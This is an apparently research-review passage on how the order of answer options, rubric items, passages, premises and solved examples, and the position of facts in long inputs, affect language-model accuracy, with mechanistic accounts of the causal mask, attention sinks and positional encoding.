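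But this is a hard test for PriDe. The model's training data had a balanced answer key, so the model was unlikely to learn a fixed preference for one position. It also scores the options directly instead of producing a letter. PriDe was designed for models that answer "A" or "B", so it may work better on them.

Shuffled training puts each question's options in a new order in every round. After four rounds, the worst-case loss was 9.5 points, little better than for the ordinary model, which saw the data only once. Four rounds with the options in a fixed order gave a loss of 14.2 points, so repeating the data increased the loss and shuffling the options reduced it. Accuracy on kinds of questions absent from the training data also fell, from 59.5% with the ordinary model to 57.1% after four shuffled rounds, which suggests overfitting.

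Averaging the option probabilities over several random orders is more reliable but takes a lot of compute. Each doubling of the number of runs removed about 30% of the remaining loss. Rotating ten options through all ten places left a loss of 8.7 points on MMLU-Pro, slightly more than the 7.8 left by eight random orders. Liu and colleagues suggest this is because rotation mostly preserves the relative order of the options. This fits Khan and colleagues' finding that the results from rotating a list disagreed with those from rotating its reverse.

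Combining answers from different orders can also make a wrong answer more stable. Song and colleagues took the most frequent choice across eight orders, which raised accuracy by only about 1 point for Jev and by 0.46 points (GPT-6.1-sol) to 5.63 points (GLM-5.3-Flash) for the generative models. When a model chose the same option in all eight orders, that option was still wrong 18–22% of the time for the generative models and more than a third of the time for Jev.

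The shortlist method removes order sensitivity completely. The model evaluates each option alone, and the program keeps the most probable ones. It then averages over all rotations of this shortlist. Since neither the shortlist nor its starting order depends on the order of the original list, the answer doesn't either. With 151 options, however, this took 98 runs on average, and the median response took 2.8 seconds, compared with 41 milliseconds for the ordinary model.

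Users of commercial generative models can try a cheaper two-stage prompt. The model first answers without seeing the options, and a second request matches this answer to one of them. Hanna and Feng found that this lowered the flip rate of GPT-4.1 mini on MMLU by 7.6 points without significantly changing accuracy. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowered accuracy by 5.8 points and did not reduce flips.

### Hiding the options from one another

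Tree attention stops the options from attending to one another, so the vector at "Mars" in the planet question depends only on the question, the word "Mars" and its position number. Moving "Mars" from first to last changes none of these, because every option starts from the same position number. The same holds in every later layer, because the vectors that "Mars" can attend to are also unchanged.

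A read-out token at the end of the input attends to the question and all the options. Attention adds up weighted values, and a sum doesn't depend on the order of its terms. Since the position numbers also give no information about the options' order, the read-out vector is the same for every order. The model scores each option by comparing its vector with the read-out vector, so each option keeps the same probability when the options are reordered. The design guarantees this whatever the weights are, whereas training on shuffled options can only encourage it.

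The cost is that only the read-out token can compare the options. This could matter for an option like "all of the above".

Hanna and Feng scored each option in a separate request, which is a more extreme case. On 78 MMLU questions with options of this kind, all four models scored 12 to 23 points lower than when they saw the complete list. Tree attention should lose less accuracy, because its read-out token can attend to every option. Separate encoding, which did badly on negated questions, isolates the options from the question as well as from each other.

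Liu and colleagues' model could have lost accuracy on unusual questions even though its average accuracy didn't change. The 78 questions made up only 7% of Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample. On MMLU-Pro, tree attention reached 37.9%, compared with 38.7% for the ordinary model and 40.4% when averaged over eight orders. The difference from the ordinary model is small, and averaging usually raises accuracy for other reasons, so these figures are weak evidence that comparing options directly helps. An invariant model also can't use the order of the options when it matters, for example when one option is "both of the first two".

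Tree attention needs only one run per question. Training took about 20% longer per step, and the median response time on MMLU-Pro rose from 35.5 to 38.7 milliseconds. A version with 4 billion weights reached 74.3% accuracy in every order of the options. The similarly sized d3-mini averaged 78.9%, but its worst-case accuracy was 72.7%. Developers can build tree attention into their models, but customers who only send text to a commercial model can't change its attention mask.

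### Models used as judges

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of another. Several studies cited by Song and colleagues found that when a judge compares two responses, swapping them can reverse its verdict. A judge that sees only one response may also be sensitive to order, because it often has to pick a score from a rubric, a list that describes what each score means, which is a form of multiple-choice question.

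Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six open models as judges of conversations, stories and summaries. They presented a five-point rubric in ten orders, so that each score appeared twice in each position. Each number moved with its description, giving orders such as 2, 3, 4, 5, 1. Across the ten orders, a preference for the number 4 therefore could not be mistaken for a preference for a position, and a judge with no position preference would choose each position 20% of the time.

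On the summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last option 31.4% of the time and the first only 11.5%. GPT-OSS-20B had the opposite preference, choosing the first 27.8% of the time and the last 16.8%. GPT-OSS-120B was close to even. All six judges are decoder-only transformers with a causal mask, so the mask alone can't explain why some prefer the first option and others the last. Differences in training or in other parts of the design must also contribute.

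When a prompt asked for scores on several criteria at once, such as coherence and fluency, changing the order of the criteria also changed the scores. The judge had no list of scores to choose from, so a preference for a certain position in the rubric could not have caused this change.

Averaging over orders brought the scores closer to human ratings mainly for strongly biased judges. When GPT-OSS-20B scored summaries, the correlation with human ratings was 0.083 higher with ten balanced orders than with ten runs in the standard order. Ten random orders worked about as well. For the judges that benefited, three orders gave roughly two thirds of the improvement.

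Xu and colleagues also report that rubric order changed which response ranked first on 15–41% of prompts. This matters when developers use the scores to choose the best of several responses or as a reward in training. Some of these changes probably involve near-ties, where either response would have been a reasonable choice.

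## The order of examples, premises and questions

Besides answer options, a prompt may contain a passage, a list of premises or solved examples. The causal mask applies to all of them, so the network encodes whatever comes first without access to what comes later.

### What each part can use

In this example, the passage is "Mara left her bag on the bank" and the question is "What did Mara leave by the river?" The table lists the information that the vectors at three positions can incorporate under each order.

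| Position | Passage first | Question first |
|---|---|---|
| "bank" | The passage up to "bank" | The whole question, and the passage up to "bank" |
| "river" | The whole passage, and the question up to "river" | The question up to "river" |
| Final position | Everything | Everything |

If the passage comes first, the network has to encode "bank" without any information about whether it means a riverside or a building. If the question comes first, the vector for "bank" can include information from "river", but the question's vectors contain nothing about the bag. As with answer options, the final position can use both the passage and the question, so neither order rules out a correct answer. The mask alone doesn't determine which order works better, because that depends on whether it helps more to use the question to interpret the passage or the passage to interpret the question.

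*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) traced these routes in Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that answers questions about images. When the question came after the image, blocking the answer position from attending to the question lowered accuracy by 5.6 points. When the question came first, the same block had no significant effect, but blocking attention to the image lowered accuracy by 9.6 points. Presumably the image positions already contained information from the question, and the answer position got it from them.

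### Passage first or question first

*Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) tested 21 open decoder-only models with 0.5 to 9 billion weights on four sets of reading questions. Average accuracy was 69.3% when the passage came before the question and options, and 54.5% when it came after them. Gemini 3 Flash, a larger commercial model, scored 87.4% and 75.5% in the same two orders. Order also mattered when there were no options. When ten of the open models wrote answers from one relevant and four irrelevant passages, putting the question first lowered their F1 score by 15.1 points.

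Ok and Lee attribute the models' worse performance with the passage last to the causal mask. Option tokens can't attend to a passage that comes after them, so their vectors contain nothing about it, and the network has to compare the options with the passage at the final position, in a single pass. Forgetting the options doesn't explain the difference, because the models could repeat them 94.7% of the time with the passage last and 93.5% with it first.

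Models without a causal mask over the prompt show much smaller gaps. The gap was 2.3 points in Flan-T5, where every position in the prompt can attend to every other, and close to zero in Dream, a 7-billion-parameter model that also attends in both directions. BERT and similar two-way models had almost no gap either, but they scored 21–24% on four-option questions, no better than guessing in either order. FalconMamba, which is not a transformer but reads strictly from left to right, had a gap of 18.5 points. These models also differ in their training, so experiments that change a single model are more informative.

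In one of three such changes, Ok and Lee blocked the options from attending to the passage in passage-first prompts, and accuracy fell from 69.3% to 42.5%. This drop overstates the effect of the causal mask, because accuracy was 12 points higher than 42.5% when the passage came last, and the options can't attend to the passage in that order either. The block must also have disrupted the models in some other way. For example, it reduced Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on science questions from 97.8% to 24.5%, about the level of guessing, but the model got 93.3% right with the passage last.

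Copying the option vectors from the passage-first version into question-first prompts raised accuracy by 6.0 points on average and by 13.6 for Qwen2.5-7B. But none of the six Llama models gained more than 1.5 points, and one lost 5.6. Repeating the options after the passage worked better, raising average accuracy on question-first prompts to 62.8% and closing more than half of the gap.

Another possible cause is familiarity, since exams usually print the passage first and the training text probably contains many exams. Ok and Lee reject this because the gap was about the same before and after post-training (14.7 and 14.1 points), and because five solved examples in the question-first format raised accuracy by only 3.1 points. But the base models had already learned from a huge amount of text in which one order may have been more common, and five examples may be too few to undo that. Repeating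 the options doesn't rule out familiarity either, because it puts them directly before the answer, where they usually appear in exams.

A cleaner test would be to train two models on the same text, one with the causal mask and one with two-way attention over the prompt. Liu and colleagues did something similar for answer options with tree attention. Ok and Lee's results make it likely that the mask causes a good part of the gap, but not that it causes all of it.

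### Repeating the whole prompt

Sending the prompt twice gets around the mask without changing the model. In the example, the input becomes passage, question, passage, question, and the second "bank" can now attend to "river" in the first copy. Every position in the second copy comes after a complete copy of the prompt, so the network can use the whole prompt when it encodes each part. The network encodes the first copy as before, but the answer no longer has to rely on that encoding alone.

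In *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) tested prompt repetition on seven commercial and open models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3. When the models answered without reasoning, repetition significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 comparisons and never significantly reduced it. The significance threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but chance alone would produce only three or four improvements and about as many reductions.

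The largest gains came on tasks designed to show the effect. When a prompt listed 50 names and then asked for the 25th, repeating the prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy from 21.3% to 97.3%. The network encodes the names in the first copy before it reaches the question, but it can use that question when it encodes the names in the second copy. On multiple-choice questions, repetition helped more when the options came before the question, as the mask explanation predicts.

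Extra length doesn't explain why doubling the prompt helped, because padding the prompt with full stops to the same length didn't help. Familiarity is also an unlikely explanation, because doubled prompts are presumably rare in training text and the second copy ends exactly as the original did.

The test can't fully isolate the mask's effect, because two copies also give the final position two places to find each fact and let the network do more computation on meaningful text. An experimenter with access to the weights could stop the second copy from attending to the first. If the gains remained, the mask explanation would be wrong.

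When Leviathan and colleagues told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt led to five improvements, one loss and 22 ties. They suggest that the models were already repeating parts of the prompt in their reasoning. *Copy Less, Ground More* (2026) confirms that newer models do this a lot. With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, between 20.0% (Claude) and 43.7% (Qwen3.5-9B) of the three-token sequences in the reasoning also occurred in the prompt. The copied text comes after the prompt, so its vectors can draw on the entire prompt.

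This would also explain why writing out the steps cut Gemini 3 Flash's gap between passage-first and question-first prompts from 11.8 points to 2.0. The gap halved in the open models Ok and Lee tested, but the smaller gap is harder to interpret because accuracy with the passage first was only 58.1% under the scoring used for written answers.

### Solved examples

Early research on prompt order focused on solved examples. Lu, Bartolo and colleagues found in *Fantastically Ordered Prompts and Where to Find Them* (2021) that the same examples could give nearly the best known accuracy in one order and little better than guessing in another. In *Calibrate Before Use* (2021), Zhao, Wallace and colleagues described three causes of this variation in GPT-3. The model favoured the label that most of the examples had (majority-label bias), the labels of the last examples (recency bias) and labels that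 are common words in the training text (common-token bias).

Their remedy, contextual calibration, measures the combined effect of these biases and corrects for it. The evaluator keeps the examples in place, replaces the question with meaningless text such as "N/A", and records the probability of each label. Suppose that after several film reviews, the last two of them positive, the model gives "positive" a probability of 0.8 and "negative" 0.2 for the review "N/A". For a real review, it gives 0.7 and 0.3. Dividing each label's probability for the real review by its probability for "N/A" gives 0.875 and 1.5. Scaled to sum to 1, these become 0.37 and 0.63, so the corrected answer is "negative".

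Unlike Batch Calibration, contextual calibration needs no other questions, so it isn't distorted when one label is correct for most of them. But it assumes that the placeholder input "N/A" is neutral, and a reader could take "N/A" as a mildly negative review. Both methods correct only biases that all questions share.

In *Order Matters*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of example order in 14 open models with up to 27 billion weights and in GPT-5-nano. For each task, they made ten sets of examples and put each set in ten orders. Accuracy varied across orders of the same set with an average standard deviation of 2.0 points, compared with 2.3 points across different sets. A standard deviation of 2 points implies a gap of roughly 6 points between the best and worst of ten orders, much smaller than the swings reported in 2021.

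GPT-5-nano's standard deviation was 2.3 points, so it was no steadier than most of the small open models. However, Li and colleagues did not rerun prompts with the order unchanged, so some of this variation may be random.

They also tried 128 orders on a separate set of questions to find good ones. On classification tasks, the order that did best on those questions reached about 99% of the accuracy of the best order on the test questions. They had sorted the examples by label before permuting them, so each order put the same labels in the same places whichever examples were used. One order worked well across ten sets of examples, which suggests that the arrangement of labels still matters, as it did for GPT-3. On mathematics problems, the best order for one dataset did no better than a random order on another.

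### Premises

The model has to combine premises, whereas solved examples only illustrate a task. For *Premise Order Matters in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2024) generated logic problems, each with 4 to 12 rules such as "If A then B", some facts about a person and a conclusion that follows from the rules and facts. The model had to write out a proof, which counted as correct only if every step was valid.

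They measured each order by τ, the share of pairs of rules that appear in the order the proof uses them minus the share that appear the other way round. A value of 1 means proof order and −1 the exact reverse. With 12 rules, all of them needed, accuracy was:

| Model | τ = 1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 0 | τ = −0.5 | τ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 96.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 84.5% | 84.0% |
| PaLM 2-L | 88.0% | 74.5% | 65.5% | 59.5% | 57.5% |
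| GPT-3.5-turbo | 30.0% | 1.0% | 0.5% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

The models tended to apply the rules in the order listed. When the next rule needed a fact they had not yet proved, they often made it up. PaLM 2-L did this in 8.5% of its proofs with τ = 1 and in 30.0% with τ = −1.

The causal mask can't fully explain this. It keeps a rule's vector from including information from later rules, but the model writes its proof after all the rules, so it can attend to any of them at any step. The model may have learned to work down the list because writers usually state things in the order they need them. Chen and colleagues leave both explanations open.

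Working through statements in the order given can also help a model by accident. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), GPT-4o read one problem's statements from top to bottom in both the original and shuffled orders, and only the shuffled order led it to the right answer. Across all such problems, shuffling raised GPT-4o's score by 8.1 points and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16.5.

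Chen and colleagues also reordered the sentences of 220 school mathematics problems. In one, Thomas withdraws $1,000 in $20 bills, loses 10 bills on the way home, spends half of the remaining bills, triples his money and changes it all into $5 bills, which gives him 240 bills. The reordered version puts the sentence about the loss last ("He lost 10 bills while getting home"). All four models solved the original and failed the reordered version. One of them subtracted the 10 bills at the end and answered 290.

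On the full set, reordering lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 85.0% for GPT-4-turbo and from 67.3% to 51.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. These drops are probably larger than random reordering would cause, because the researchers chose the new orders partly by running a program that tried different ones until a model failed.

Newer tests don't repeat this design exactly. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, reshuffling up to 1,023 statements about who is in front of whom changed the accuracy of GPT models by at most 1.4 points. Rewriting all the statements from "A is in front of B" to "B is behind A" lowered accuracy by a further 9.1 points for GPT-4.1 and 11.2 points for GPT-5. But the statements were in random order both before and after reshuffling, so the test can't show whether proof order still has an advantage. A single statement about the person at one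 end can also be enough to answer the question, so the models may not have needed to combine statements.

The same study tested GPT-5.4 on original and altered versions of problems that differed in both order and phrasing. Its two answers agreed 79.2% of the time without reasoning and 99.4% at high reasoning effort. But with 2,048 people in the line, accuracy at high effort fell from 94.0% on the original version to 65.0% on the altered one. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (2026) isolates the effect of order better, by comparing clauses in the order a program generated them with the same clauses in random order. It found significant differences for every type of problem. For one type, shuffling helped, perhaps because it separated related clauses that together suggested a wrong structure. Reasoning models are therefore still sensitive to premise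 order on at least some problems.

A model can cope with changes in the order of premises while still representing each order differently. In *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning*, Tao (2026) gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion weights rules such as F(3) = 7 and G(7) = −2, mixed with irrelevant rules, and asked for G(F(3)). Each of 100 problems appeared in 50 orders. Tao then measured the distance between the average vectors for different orders, relative to the variation among problems in the same order. This relative distance tended to be larger in more accurate models, with rank correlations of 0.62 to 0.86 in three versions of the task. In the version with the longest chain of rules, the correlation was no longer significant once Tao allowed for model size.

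This is some evidence against Liu and Chu's suggestion that models are sensitive to prompts because they spread equivalent ones apart. But it is only a correlation, and Tao measured average accuracy rather than how often answers changed when the order did.

People are sensitive to premise order too. Chen and colleagues cite psychological studies in which people preferred premises in the order they would use them, though order made little difference to their accuracy on simple "if P then Q" problems. In other problems, reversing the premises can stop people from drawing a tempting but invalid conclusion, and *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) reports the same effect in most of the language models tested.

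Chen and colleagues argue that the effect is much larger in language models than in people, but they did not give people their 12-rule problems, so the size of the difference is uncertain. People and models differ more clearly in how they can return to an early premise. A person who reaches the end of a problem can reread the premise knowing what it is for. A decoder-only model can attend to the premise again, but it computes new vectors for it only if the text is repeated.

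## Where information sits in a long input

Moving one fact within a long input, with everything else unchanged, is a simpler test than rearranging premises. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) found that models often did best when the fact was near the beginning or end, and much worse when it was in the middle. The effect is now usually called "lost in the middle", after the paper.

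### The U-shaped curve

The main test that *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) describes used a prompt with a question and a set of documents, only one of which held the answer. Researchers moved that document among the others and measured accuracy at each position. The question and the documents stayed the same, so only the order of the documents could explain a systematic difference in accuracy. The test can still understate the effect of position, because a model that learned the answer in training gets the question right wherever the document is.

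Their second test avoids this problem. The prompt is a long JSON file of keys and values, and the model has to return the value for a given key. In both tests, accuracy was often higher when the relevant information was near the beginning or end of the input than when it was in the middle, but this wasn't true of every model. Claude-1.3 was nearly perfect at every position in the key-value test. High accuracy at the beginning was less expected than at the end, since most of the earlier studies that Liu, Lin and colleagues cite had found that language models rely on recent text.

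In models from 2024, the curve of accuracy by position was already closer to a slope than a U. *HELMET* (2024), a benchmark for long inputs, placed the needed fact at six evenly spaced depths in inputs of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best when the fact was near the end. Some, including Llama 3, still favoured the beginning, but in long inputs accuracy was often higher in the middle than at the start.

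None of these tests shows how position affects accuracy in 2026 models. Herasimchyk and colleagues measured a different quantity, how strongly each input position influences the next token, in open models that include the somewhat newer Qwen3-8B and SmolLM3-3B, both from 2025. They found that influence peaked at both ends of 2,048-token inputs, though the size of the peaks varied from model to model. Most theories of how position affects accuracy are attempts to explain this influence curve.

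### A worked example with four tokens

A simplified network with only uniform attention and residual connections shows how the architecture can favour both ends of the input. Each position gives equal weight to itself and every earlier position, so row i of the attention matrix M has 1/i in each column j ≤ i and 0 in the rest. With four tokens, the last row is (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼), so in one layer of attention the last position draws equally on all four tokens.

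In the second layer, the last position averages the four vectors that the first layer produced. The vector at position 1 contains only token 1, the vector at position 2 contains equal parts of tokens 1 and 2, and so on. Token 1 contributes to all four vectors, so its share is (1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼)/4 = 0.52. Token 4 contributes only to the fourth, so its share is ¼ × ¼ = 0.06. These shares are entries in the last row of M².

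Residual connections let part of each vector skip attention. If they carry half of the state, each layer applies

N = ½I + ½M

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector as it was. Two layers give N² = ¼I + ½M + ¼M². In the last row, the whole of the first term goes to token 4, whose share rises from 0.06 to 0.39. The table shows the last position's shares for this network and two deeper ones:

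| Network | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 layers, attention only | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
| 2 layers, half residual | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 24 layers, half residual | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 24 layers, nine tenths residual | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.15 |

In the two-layer network with residual connections, contributions by position form a U, with tokens near the start and end contributing more than those in the middle. With 24 layers and the same mix of attention and residual connections, almost everything comes from token 1, because information passes through attention many more times and the causal mask lets it move only from earlier positions to later ones. The U returns if attention supplies just a tenth of each layer's output, so whether a deep network has a U depends on how strong attention is relative to the residual connections.

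### Three theories of the influence curve

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), Wu, Wang and colleagues proved that, in attention without residual connections, the first token's share of the attention accumulated across layers approaches 1 at every position as the number of layers grows. After t layers, the share of a later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)ᵗ, where C and ε are constants between 0 and 1. The proof assumes that the network's weights are bounded. It works because softmax never gives an attention weight of exactly zero, so some of the first token's information reaches every position in every layer.

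The result doesn't depend on uniform attention, but it overstates the effect, since real networks with dozens of layers still use the end of their input. Chowdhury reports that Wu and colleagues themselves identified this mismatch as an open problem.

Herasimchyk and colleagues added the residual connections. Their version of N gives attention a share λ that can differ from layer to layer. They proved that the first token ends up with all the influence if the sum of λ over the layers grows without limit as depth increases, and that later tokens keep some influence if the sum stays finite. Any share that is the same in every layer therefore leads to collapse eventually, even the one tenth in the table's last row.

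They then estimated λ in ten trained models by comparing the lengths of the vectors that attention and the residual connections contribute. To measure influence, they made small changes to each token's input vector and recorded the effect on the probability of the predicted next token. They compared the predicted and measured curves using the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance, as a fraction of the input's length, that influence would have to move to turn one curve into the other.

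For inputs of 256 tokens, the mean distance across 30 settings (ten models and three collections of text) was 0.62 with attention alone, 0.60 with equal mixing, where residual connections carry half the state, and 0.09 with the estimated values of λ. The first two predictions are easy to beat because, at these depths, they put most of the influence near the first token. With 2,048 tokens, the estimated values still gave the smallest distance in every model, but sometimes only by a small margin. For the 7-billion-parameter version of BLOOM, an older open model, the distance was 0.14, compared with 0.15 for equal mixing.

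An intervention gives better evidence for this mechanism. Herasimchyk and colleagues multiplied the attention output in every layer of six models by 0.8 or 1.2. Their theory correctly predicted whether the influence of the first 26 and last 26 positions would rise or fall in all 24 comparisons, although four of the changes were too small to distinguish from zero. In BLOOM, weakening attention lowered the first 26 positions' share of influence by 0.74 percentage points, compared with a predicted 1.21.

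In the networks with random weights that Chowdhury studied, attention is close to uniform, so the four-token calculation extends to any number of tokens. For attention alone and a very long input, the influence of a token at a fraction x of the way through is

(ln 1/x)ᴴ⁻¹ / (H − 1)!

where H is the number of layers. With one layer this equals 1 everywhere, so there is no position bias. With two it equals ln(1/x), which is about 4.6 near the start (x = 0.01), 0.7 in the middle and 0 at the end. Residual connections add a spike at the last token.

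The combined formula ranked positions by influence in an untrained Qwen2-0.5B almost exactly as the measurements did, with a correlation of 0.99. Untrained GPT-2 models also had a U-shaped influence curve. In Qwen, a small model, ordinary training increased the ratio of influence between the most and least influential positions from about 100 to about 1,000.

Chowdhury calls the middle a "dead zone" because the factorial in the formula becomes enormous in deep networks. That applies only to information that goes through attention in every layer. Information can also skip some layers through residual connections, which is why the measured gap is only a factor of 100.

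A more serious problem is that the untrained curve can't explain why models are good at finding facts in the last document. Herasimchyk and colleagues proved that, with uniform attention, influence declines until the second-to-last token and rises only at the last one. The four-token example has the same shape. In an ordinary prompt the question comes after the documents, so the last token isn't part of any document. Chowdhury found a wider peak in the trained Qwen, covering the last 10–15% of tokens, so training must have widened it.

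### Positional encoding

Positional encoding is one way a trained network can favour a wider stretch of recent text. The simplest case is ALiBi, which subtracts m(i − j) from the attention score between positions i and j, so more distant tokens get less weight. In a single layer, influence then falls steadily with distance. Over many layers, however, the causal mask gives earlier tokens more routes to the final position. Wu and colleagues estimate that the two effects balance at a distance of about

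t/(eᵐ − 1)

tokens, where t is the number of layers. With 24 layers and m = 0.1, influence peaks about 228 tokens before the final position. With m = 1, it peaks about 14 tokens before it. More layers shift the peak towards the beginning, and a stronger penalty shifts it towards the end.

RoPE creates the same trade-off, but Wu and colleagues find that its effect is much weaker. They analyse the slowest-rotating components of the queries and keys, which earlier research suggests models use most. These components rotate by about 1/10,000 of a radian per token, so their rotation differs by only about 6 degrees between tokens 1,000 positions apart.

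Chowdhury's finding that RoPE makes no difference applies to untrained networks. Random queries and keys have no preferred direction, so rotating them doesn't change the scores on average. Queries and keys in a trained network do have preferred directions, so rotation can systematically raise or lower a score. Chowdhury therefore goes too far in concluding that flattening RoPE only treats a symptom.

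Wu and colleagues trained small networks with and without positional encoding. Each input contained eight labelled items, and the network had to give the label of the item that matched a query. In one experiment, the matching item was always first or last in the training data. Networks with RoPE or the original sinusoidal encoding learned to favour both positions, while those with only the causal mask learned to favour the first but not the last. A causal network may therefore need positional encoding to learn a preference for the end of the input.

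### Attention sinks

An attention sink is a token that receives very large attention weights in many heads (the parallel copies of attention within a layer), even though it carries little meaning. It is usually the first token. A common explanation is that softmax makes each head's attention weights add up to one, so the weight has to go somewhere even when no token is relevant, and every position can attend to the first token.

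The mask helps determine where sinks form. Wu and colleagues point to experiments by Gu and colleagues in which each position could attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens. The sink still formed at the start of the whole input, not at the start of each window. When every position could attend to a group of tokens at the start, all of them became sinks. This matches the theory, in which influence collapses onto whatever tokens can reach every position, directly or through other tokens. Replacing softmax with a function that can give zero weight reduced the sinks.

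But a token can have a strong influence without being a sink. In an untrained network, the last of 2,048 positions gives the first token a weight of only about 1/2,048, the same as every other token. The first token is still influential because its information also arrives through all the tokens in between. Chowdhury describes this influence as the true origin of sinks, but his networks have no unusually large weights at initialisation, so training must create them. Conversely, a large weight has little effect if the value vector it multiplies is close to zero.

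Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025), in another paper titled *Lost in the Middle*, tested what sinks do. They trained models to recall lists of words, then disrupted the attention layers in which the first token received an average weight above 0.8. When models had to recall the whole list, accuracy fell most for the first word but also fell across the rest. When they had to recall only the last few words, accuracy did not change significantly. Sinks therefore seem to support recall from the whole input, as well as the preference for its beginning. However, disrupting a whole layer also removes whatever else that layer does, so the drop in accuracy may not be due to the sinks alone.

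### A curve learned from the training data

Salvatore and colleagues see the U-shaped curve as an adaptation to what models have to retrieve during training. Some predictions need information from anywhere in the text, while others mainly need the most recent part. To imitate these demands, they trained two sizes of GPT-2 and a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 from scratch on two memory tasks from psychology. Each input was a list of 64 items. In free recall, the model had to output the whole list in any order. In running span, it had to output only the last one to seven items.

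Models trained on free recall got nearly every word right but tended to start their recall with the first word in the list. Models trained on running span were better at recalling words nearer the end. GPT-2 models trained on both tasks together had U-shaped accuracy across the full list, highest at the start and end. Models trained to fill gaps in sequences of symbols, a task closer to next-token prediction, gave a similar result when some gaps came from anywhere in the sequence and others from near the end.

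The preference for the end follows directly from the training data. Nothing in the data favours the beginning, so Salvatore and colleagues attribute that preference to the architecture. A recurrent network, which also processes text from left to right, started its recall at the beginning too. T5, whose encoder can attend in both directions, was about equally likely to start anywhere. Their theory therefore agrees with the architectural one that left-to-right processing favours the beginning, and differs from it mainly over the end.

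Wu and colleagues' experiments with small networks also suggest that the training data matter. When the matching item was equally likely to be in any position, deeper networks increasingly favoured early items, but accuracy did not form a U-shaped curve. That curve appeared only when the training data placed the matching item more often at both ends. Salvatore and colleagues produced a U-shaped curve with training data that did not favour the beginning. The two studies' tasks and networks differ too much to tell which result is the better guide to models trained on ordinary text.

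The architectural theories explain why an untrained network already has a U-shaped influence curve, but they explain differences between models less well. Llama 3.2 has a causal mask and residual connections, yet after training on both memory tasks it recalled the full list almost perfectly, with no U-shaped accuracy curve. Only the order in which it listed the words still favoured the two ends. Different training data, model sizes and positional encodings could all produce such differences.

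*Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context* (2024) is a more direct test because it changes only the training data. To teach the model that the answer could be anywhere, the researchers generated questions about inputs of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. Some questions needed a detail from one passage of about 128 tokens, and others needed two or more such passages. The researchers report that training Mistral-7B on these questions produced a model, FILM-7B, that largely overcomes the loss of information in the middle. If so, the drop in accuracy is not an architectural limitation, since more training on suitable data can remove most of it.

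The mathematics also allows curves that are not U-shaped. Herasimchyk and colleagues give an example with three tokens, a causal mask and residual connections, in which tokens 1, 2 and 3 contribute 0.02, 0.84 and 0.14 to the last position. Token 2 dominates because token 3 puts 98% of its attention on token 2, which puts 99% of its attention on itself. Huan and Yuan (2026) likewise find, in *An Adjoint-Sensitivity Framework for Lost-in-the-Middle Phenomena in Causal Residual Transformers*, that neither the mask nor the residual connections alone force a U-shaped curve. They derive extra conditions under which one must occur.

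The evidence best fits the view that the architecture favours the beginning of the input even before training, and that training then strengthens, widens or partly cancels this bias. How much each contributes to the curve in a particular commercial model is unknown.

### From influence to accuracy

Neither account yet explains how influence on the output relates to correct answers. Liu, Lin and colleagues measured accuracy, whereas Chowdhury measured influence, as did Herasimchyk and colleagues, who leave the connection to future work. Salvatore and colleagues measured accuracy, but not whether the influence curve changed with it.

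A U-shaped influence curve need not produce a U-shaped accuracy curve, because influence curves are averaged over many texts, while retrieval depends on a single prompt. If the prompt asks for the value of a key, a trained attention head can match that key and give its value most of the weight, even in the middle of the file. An average over ordinary text would hardly show this ability. Chowdhury's trained model showed a similar effect on a larger scale. When he joined 300-token excerpts from different documents, influence peaked sharply where each new document began. The untrained model had no such peaks, so training had taught the network to respond to content as well as position.

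A fact with little influence can also be enough to produce the correct answer. Suppose a fact raises the correct answer's score by 2 points when it is in the middle of the input and by 5 when it is at the end. If the best alternative leads by less than 2 points without the fact, the model answers correctly in both cases, so accuracy stays flat even though the fact's influence varies. If the lead is between 2 and 5 points, the model answers correctly only when the fact is at the end. This may be one reason why the accuracy curve is often flatter in more capable models, which have larger margins on easy questions.

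Uneven influence can be useful. In ordinary text, the words just before the next token usually help predict it more than words several pages back do, so a good predictor should give them more influence. The measurements average over such text and can't be used to separate a useful preference for recent words from a harmful one.

To connect influence with accuracy, researchers would have to change the influence curve and measure accuracy at each position in the same model. The scaling experiment did the first part by weakening attention by 20%, which moved influence towards the end. If influence determines accuracy, this should also have made facts near the end easier to find and facts near the beginning harder to find. Researchers could check this by running the document test on the altered models.

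### Changing attention or position numbers

Several remedies act on the network without retraining it. One subtracts the part of attention that depends only on position. Suppose a model gives a document at the beginning 0.25 of its attention and one in the middle 0.10, and that position alone accounts for 0.22 and 0.05. Subtracting these leaves 0.03 and 0.05, so the middle document now ranks as more relevant. Chowdhury reports that a correction of this kind, developed by Hsieh and colleagues in 2024, significantly improved the use of text in the middle. The correction assumes that subtraction can separate the effects of position and relevance, which may not be true for every question.

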